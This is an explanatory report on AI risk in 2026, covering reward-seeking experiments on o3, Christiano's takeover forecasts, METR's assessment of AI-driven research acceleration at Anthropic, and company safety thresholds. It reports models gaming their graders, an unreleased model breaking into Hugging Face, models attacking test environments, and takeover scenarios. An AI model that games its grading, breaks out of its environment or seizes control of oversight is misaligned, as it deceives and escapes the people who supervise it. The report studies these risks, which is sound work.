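The bigger difficulty is that tendencies can change a lot from one model to the next. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which also practised on early versions of tasks that teach a model to respect limits, such as an impossible task that rewards it only for accepting failure. The company released the other version, which its staff found more usable, but now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, its researchers continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with more tasks of this kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

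This is encouraging because it shows that developers can improve a model's tendencies. But they can also make them worse by accident, and a family's abilities seldom decline in the same way. The 3.1% figure is good news about Mythos 5.2 as Anthropic trained it, but it is weak evidence about the next model in the family and no protection against someone who wants to misuse a stolen copy.

### Learning to please the grader

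Developers might be able to train away recklessness. They would find it harder to deal with a reward-seeker, a model that has learned to aim for high scores from its grader, the automated process that marks its answers in training. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeker acts just like a model that has the goals its developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that are loyal to their developers from models that seek reward. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise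 to a supervisor. A loyal model should break the promise less often after training on the first set, and a reward-seeker should break it less often after training on the second.

They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a single run of reinforcement learning:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
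|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In similar experiments on harmless choices of coding style, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to cheat on its tasks. The average gap on one coding choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

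None of the o3 versions had received safety training, so these figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The effect may also not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This is evidence against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning will produce a reward-seeker, though one attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the original result.

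The variety of a model's training may affect what it tends to do. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. The framework predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If they all involve one kind of task, the model can become very good at the tricks specific to that task. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each set of tricks gets only 10 rounds, but the model can use all 1,000 to practice the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a simpler model, provided seeking reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific tricks do.

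This is awkward for developers, who vary the training to get general abilities. But honesty, or doing what the user meant, could also be a strategy that works in many settings. OpenAI reports that training models on beneficial traits improved their behaviour on unfamiliar tests, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a model can learn to cheat its grader without becoming severely misaligned in other ways. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise describes it as far from certain that models will come to care mainly about scoring well. Much probably depends on the graders, because training will favour cheating if cheating regularly scores better than honest work.

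A reward-seeker may behave very well under competent supervision. It becomes dangerous when supervision is absent or easy to fool, or when the surest way to get a high score is to take control of the grading. The earlier calculation about the off switch then applies, because power would help it get a high score just as it would help with other goals.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2021 that AI progress would be smooth, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. That November, he began a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance of this at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI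 board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

His main reason is that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the scoring. He also expects their abilities to grow extremely fast. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. If his 10% rests on the same assumptions, it implies that such a system would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a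 superintelligence under control.

The strongest contrary argument starts from how models behave now. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he even suggests that the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection might be preferable to a typical person's. The break-ins of 2026 were more serious than the misbehaviour Anthropic had reported before, but the company found no hidden aims in the cases it assessed, and newer models do better on its tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people can limit what a misbehaving model has access to. On this view, developers have time to find and fix bad tendencies before they become catastrophic.

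Hubinger doesn't draw that conclusion and remains very worried about future models. The contrary case is persuasive for today's models, whose mistakes researchers can still recognise and correct. Christiano is worried about systems whose work people can't reliably judge, and progress with today's models is only limited evidence about such systems. But neither the break-ins nor the reward-seeking experiments support his dates, which depend on how soon a superintelligence arrives. He expects AI systems to do much of the work of building it.

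## Is speeding up AI research the decisive step?

A model that helps researchers find better ways to train its successors could cause a dangerous system to arrive years earlier than it otherwise would, leaving companies and governments less time to prepare. This could happen even if the model isn't dangerous itself. It might refuse every request about weapons, make no attempt to gain power and run only on its developer's computers.

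A model that works as a researcher contributes to later systems in an unusual way, by supplying labour. Its successor doesn't have to resemble it, whereas later models copied the transformer's design. A GPT could help to discover the brain-like AI that Byrnes fears, even if language models themselves never become dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly is also harder to apply to AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model runs. Narayanan made an exception for recursive self-improvement.

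METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months. Some people instead expect a useful boost that soon fades.

### When progress feeds on itself

Each improvement in AI has two effects on the next one. It makes AI more useful to researchers, so they get more done each month. It also uses up an easy idea, so the next improvement takes more research. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger than the second.

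Suppose each gain of a given size multiplies the research done per month by *r*, and multiplies the research needed for the next equal gain by *c*. Each gain then takes *c* ÷ *r* times as long as the one before. The intervals shrink if *r* is greater than *c*, and they lengthen if it is smaller. Here is an example with invented numbers in which *r* is 1.5 and the first gain needs 60 units of research:

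| | Research done per month | Time needed if *c* = 1.3 | Time needed if *c* = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gain | 10 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second gain | 15 | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |
| Third gain | 22.5 | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth gain | 33.75 | 3.9 months | 8.7 months |

If *c* stayed at 1.3 forever, any number of gains would fit into 45 months. That is impossible in practice, so *r* would have to fall or *c* rise at some point, and the practical question is how capable AI would be by then. If *c* is 1.7, progress slows down even though AI makes researchers 50% more productive with every gain. Evidence that AI helps researchers is therefore not enough to show that progress will accelerate.

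The table leaves out hiring and new computers. Before AI could help much, companies kept up a fairly steady pace of progress by adding staff and compute fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI's help comes on top of that, so researchers look for it by checking whether progress is faster than before.

### The work that still takes human time

AI can't speed up research very much if people still have to do part of it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days of that work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the whole project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster.

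Even an infinitely fast AI would leave those 20 days, which limits the speed-up to fivefold. If AI could instead do 90% of the work at the original tenfold speed, the project would take 19 days. At this stage, the share of the work AI can do therefore matters more than how fast it does that share.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. This figure counts running time rather than useful work, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI has in effect quadrupled its research staff. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

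The 100-day example is a little too pessimistic, because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tested that assumption with a figure from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and every result needed a fixed ratio of code to other work. Instant coding would then double their time for other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. Since the amount rose eightfold, either they have found ways to substitute code for other work or much of the new code is worth little.

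Kwa's formula implies that, with moderate substitution, each researcher becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. He considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, and people now write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand.

Asking the researchers doesn't settle the matter. In an early-2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but speed and value remain different things. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants reported working three times as fast, while putting the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. (Both figures are medians.)

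### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

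The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models in the chart rules out an explanation that public models alone leave open: that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with the same pace before and after it. METR could include the unreleased models because it knew when most Anthropic employees first had access to each one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful in the assessment. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

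The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of analysing the scores. Other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are less reliable.

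METR judges overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is unlikely that their expectations biased them toward finding one.

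METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR thinks other causes contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". So if AI did cause most of the acceleration, it did so by working with people.

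Readers can't check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted "a majority" of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern. But the redactions leave the public with a measurement compatible with anything from almost no change to nearly a tripling, along with the opinion of people who have seen more of the evidence.

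METR's opinion deserves considerable weight. METR controlled its own conclusions and was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work. But even the redacted evidence doesn't settle the question. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very uncertain how to combine it.

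### Is it AI or more computing power?

A new training idea usually needs a trial run, and trial runs need chips. Researchers who have ideas ten times faster gain little if each idea then waits in a queue. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, labour has to increase about 3.5-fold to double the speed of research. The 2.8-fold increase that Kwa got from the code figures would make research only about 1.8 times as fast.

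Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the increase in labour must have been much larger. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. She assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally to finding new methods, so labour has to increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings her estimate for today to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold.

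Cotra starts from a doubling caused by AI and infers that researchers must be working as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Anyone who finds that hard to believe, for example because people at OpenAI still have to intervene in so many tasks, has a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole doubling. Kwa's much lower figure doesn't settle whether it did, because he counted only help with coding and used data from the spring.

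Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that part of the faster progress came from giving researchers more chips for experiments. Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this if AI made its researchers more productive. After allowing for the extra chips, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Under Greenblatt's formula, for example, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the speed of research, but doubling labour alone makes it only 46% faster.

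METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because the compute used to train a finished model doesn't include the compute used for all the experiments beforehand. Anthropic's total spending on compute has certainly risen. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But rapid growth can't explain an acceleration unless the growth itself got faster, and these figures cover more than research. Tadepalli has shown that Anthropic had a motive to speed up its purchases for research, which is weaker evidence than a record of when it did so.

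For someone worried about a dangerous successor, the total pace of research matters, whether the speedup comes from more compute or from AI. Kwa calculates that research would go about five times as fast if compute rose eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next, because chip production and investors' money limit how fast a company can add compute, whereas improving a model makes every copy a better researcher.

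### From "very low" risk to a possible warning

Anthropic's statements about automated research changed quickly in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey behind it was small, offered only coarse answer choices and counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also considered only full automation, leaving out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research while people were still involved.

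METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but it found newer evidence reassuring, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

In April, Anthropic said that the acceleration of its research was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. By August, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a much less definite private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of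 1.97.

The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic had made it an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

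METR's two conclusions about the August report are compatible because the threshold concerns how fast models are improving, and a company can improve harmless models very fast. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the measurement could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody will be able to say on which day Anthropic crossed the threshold. The company's move from "well short of" a doubling to almost one in about four months is more informative. Reporting delays also matter more as the pace rises. At twice the old speed, a report published three months late misses as much progress as used to take six months.

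### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

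In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The two statements are hard to reconcile if "recursive self-improvement" means a loop that keeps getting faster. They fit together better if Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI helps to build its successors. New ideas take more effort to find over time, so AI could be doing a growing share of the work and only just offset the added difficulty. In the earlier notation, this happens when *r* and *c* are about equal, and the index would rise in a straight line. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. A measured trend is still better evidence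 than a remark in an interview about new products.

Google's report is good evidence that having AI write most of a company's code doesn't automatically double its progress. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because the companies have different models and use them differently. Anthropic's researchers might be further ahead in automating their work. But Google's result is consistent with METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models, and it is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's 1.9 represents the pace of the whole field.

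Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader case for doubt, using data about agents at work inside Google and OpenAI. OpenAI published its data in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Naam's comparisons imply that agents succeed 80% of the time only on jobs that would take a person up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An extrapolation from METR's test results gives a limit of almost 27 hours for the best models in September. When Naam matched the models more closely, the extrapolated limit was still 33 times the one for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google.

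Some of the difference comes from the tasks, since employees may ask for impossible things, while test designers try to avoid impossible tasks. Researchers also don't need 80% reliability to benefit. An agent that goes wrong once during a six-hour job may still save its user most of the day. Naam's figures are therefore compatible with a large speed-up for people who supervise agents closely, but they are some evidence against agents replacing those people within months.

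### What would show a self-sustaining loop?

METR's main result compares two rates, and a doubled rate won't necessarily keep rising. In a loop where *r* exceeds *c*, it would. If a given gain used to take six months and now takes three, the next gain in such a loop should take less than three months, and the one after that even less. METR's eleven weeks were too short to observe this.

If Cotra is right, even a straight line would be a warning. Because ideas get harder to find and human staff can't grow much faster than before, AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz likewise thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Both forecasts assume nothing gets in the way. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up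 the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is somewhat alarming, but Anthropic redacted METR's details about bottlenecks, so other people can't judge how hard METR was able to look.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: more capable models must supply more research labour, that labour must increase total research, and the extra research must produce more capable models. He considers the first link much stronger than he did before METR's assessment, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large increase in labour.

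He is less sure about the second. Progress has roughly doubled even though, in his view, only labour has grown faster than before. This rules out the strictest view, that extra labour is useless without extra compute, unless Tadepalli is right that research compute sped up too. But Davidson always thought a shortage of compute was more likely to limit progress later. Some new methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, so adding researchers to run small experiments wouldn't reveal it. He thinks the third link is only a little stronger than he had believed, and that the evidence for a loop "could go either way".

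A clearer test would be whether progress keeps accelerating from one generation of models to the next while a company's research compute stays constant, or at least grows no faster than it used to. If it did, more chips couldn't explain the acceleration. Companies are unlikely to run this experiment on purpose, but a shortage of memory chips or an agreement to limit compute might create the same conditions. In the meantime, records of how much compute goes to experiments would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their compute, how much of the research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents.

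Knowing which decisions people still make would also help. A loop that depends on human judgment can go only as fast as the people making the judgments, a limit like the 20 days in the earlier example. A model would be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop if it picked a research direction, ran the experiments, recognised which results mattered and produced a better model, with people doing little besides approving the plan. By September, OpenAI claimed only what it called a research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

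Any such test also faces Lewis's objection that AI ability has no equal units, which leaves "the next equal gain" undefined. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing research tasks in advance, using the old pace of progress to forecast when AI will be able to do each one, and checking whether AI beats those forecasts by a growing margin.

Automating research could be the decisive step even without a self-sustaining loop. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if the pace never increases after that. If progress were three times faster, researchers who expected to have six years to solve a safety problem would have two. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could also work on safety, but says it can't assume that safety will keep up. Safety may lag because reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answer, and nobody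 yet has a reliable automatic check for whether a model can be trusted.

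## Where do companies and governments draw the line?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that lists dangerous abilities and what the company will do when a model has them. Governments mostly use a cruder line, the amount of compute used in training. Both kinds of line ran into problems in 2026. OpenAI released a model that had crossed the highest threshold in its policy, less than a month after first suspecting that the model might do so. Some of Anthropic's leading models were trained with too little compute to count as frontier models under California law.

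### Three sets of thresholds

The three policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. They don't cover the same dangers:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
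| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, with nuclear and radiological |
| Hacking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | No | Yes, provisionally |
| Automating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting against its operators | Under study, no threshold | Yes | Yes, at a lower level of harm |

Even where all three cover a danger, they define it differently. Here are their thresholds for AI research:

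| | What the model can do or has done |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Anthropic | Could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely |
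| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

METR thinks AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A doubling would probably cross Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold and might cross Anthropic's, but it would be far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

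Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean two years of progress in one. If more compute and better methods normally have the same effect as increasing compute ninefold each year, a doubled pace has the effect of an 81-fold increase (nine times nine). In July, Anthropic added that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Google DeepMind's steady line could therefore be consistent with a great deal of automated research and still not meet this part of Anthropic's definition.

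### What a company does after a crossing

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level. At the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for a model that dangerous.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body then decides whether it agrees. For dangers from misuse, the company needs this approval before a public release, but not before using the model internally or developing it further. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the latest revision but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

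Anthropic has changed its approach the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. It has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

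Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. In the first, it clearly leads every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which seems to me the most likely situation. Anthropic has clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and has written in its policy that it would strongly consider doing so. Its argument against pausing alone is serious, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

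### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI was the first of the three to announce that a model might have reached Critical, its highest level for hacking. On August 7, 2026, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. During a recent test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

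On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections before releasing it on September 3, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

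OpenAI's case for the release depended on those protections. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests when testers tried to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for the company's other filters to catch. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

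Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule is debatable. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before announcing that Astra had crossed the line. OpenAI could reply that it had specified suitable safeguards by then, which is all the rule requires. But the rule's words "halt further development" did not lead to a long stop.

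Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI now thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. The company hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more compute. In September it went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing *any* frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put the line at training, well before anyone considers a release.

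### Which dangers deserve a threshold?

Before setting a threshold, a company has to decide which dangers to include. A set of four criteria for this appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve companies' policies. The criteria are Meta's, from its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, and an outcome has to meet all of them:

- *Plausible* means that someone can describe a chain of causes leading from the AI system to the outcome.
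- *Catastrophic* means that the harm would be devastating and on a large scale.
- *Net new* means that people can't already cause this outcome with existing tools, at the same scale, at the same cost, or with the same kind of attacker.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable* means that people would feel the harm at once, or would have no practical way to prevent or repair it once the outcome had occurred.

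OpenAI credits Meta as a partial source for its list of five criteria. OpenAI's list adds a requirement that researchers can measure the danger, and it uses "severe" instead of "catastrophic".

Applying Meta's criteria to MuZero and a recent GPT model gives very different results:

| | MuZero playing games | GPT-6 Astra attacking critical computer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible? | No, nobody can describe the chain | Yes |
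| Catastrophic? | No | Possibly, depending on the target and how the failure spreads |
| Net new? | No | Probably, since it needs no human to guide each step |
| Instantaneous or irremediable? | No | Often instantaneous, though people can repair many systems |

GPT-3 would probably not have met the "net new" criterion, because people could already produce convincing nonsense, though at greater expense. A GPT model that helped novices cause a pandemic would clearly meet the "catastrophic" and "irremediable" criteria. Whether today's models meet the "net new" criterion in biology is uncertain, for the reasons the laboratory trials showed.

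MuZero meets none of the criteria for a present danger. But the criteria apply to what a system could bring about, so they can't be used to tell whether its method would become dangerous when scaled or contribute to something worse. They also fit sudden disasters better than slow ones. If companies gradually handed control of money and machinery to AI systems, as in Karnofsky's scenario, the harm wouldn't be instantaneous, so it would count only if somebody could show in advance that it would become irreversible.

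### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for risk

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, while a risk threshold depends on how likely and how severe harm would be, given safeguards and access.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills thousands of people. With good safeguards, the chance is 1 in 50,000. If thieves copy the model and remove the safeguards, it rises to 1 in 500. The theft doesn't change the model's capabilities, so the model stays on the same side of any capability threshold, but its risk now exceeds the developer's risk threshold.

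People care about risk, so a risk threshold seems better in principle. Stelling and colleagues think companies should state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on this, often because the companies' frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Those scores predate the 2026 revisions, but Google DeepMind's current framework still relies on an "acceptable" level of risk without giving a number.

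Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Carlsmith's own estimates for power-seeking AI ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so it would be hard to enforce a limit of 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold is a substitute that people can test, at least roughly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats both setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept as unsolved problems.

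Companies also have very different amounts of harm in mind. OpenAI calls harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean threats to humanity's existence or to the basic stability of global systems. A model could cross OpenAI's line without bringing a global catastrophe noticeably closer.

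Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, are more concerned about who sets the line. They point out that food and drug companies can't decide alone whether their products are safe enough, and want governments, universities and civil society to help set AI thresholds. Independent thresholds would at least stop a company from loosening a rule as its own model approached it, but an outside body would still have to rely on the same imperfect tests.

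### More dangerous than what?

Both kinds of threshold need a baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. Because these baselines stay fixed, a rival's release of a similar model doesn't lower a model's assessed risk.

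The baseline can change when a company decides how to respond to a model that has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, the risk added by its own release, called marginal risk, is probably small.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can let total risk rise without limit. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1%, and no company releases a model that adds more than 0.25 percentage points to the risk from models already available. If ten releases each add 0.2 points, all ten pass, and the chance reaches 3%. If the companies had compared each release with the original 1%, the second would have failed, because the total increase would already have been 0.4 points.

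The same reasoning can fail even without new releases. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the danger, even though the five models together create all of it.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for judging whether one release will change what attackers can do. A company that withholds a model that has many substitutes may give up a great deal and protect nobody. But marginal risk can't show whether the overall level of risk is tolerable, and Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

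Anthropic tries to guard against this in its policy. The company says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules make the marginal-risk argument more visible and harder to use casually, but they don't limit the total risk.

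### What the laws count

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can argue for an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer. Its criteria include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and how many people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

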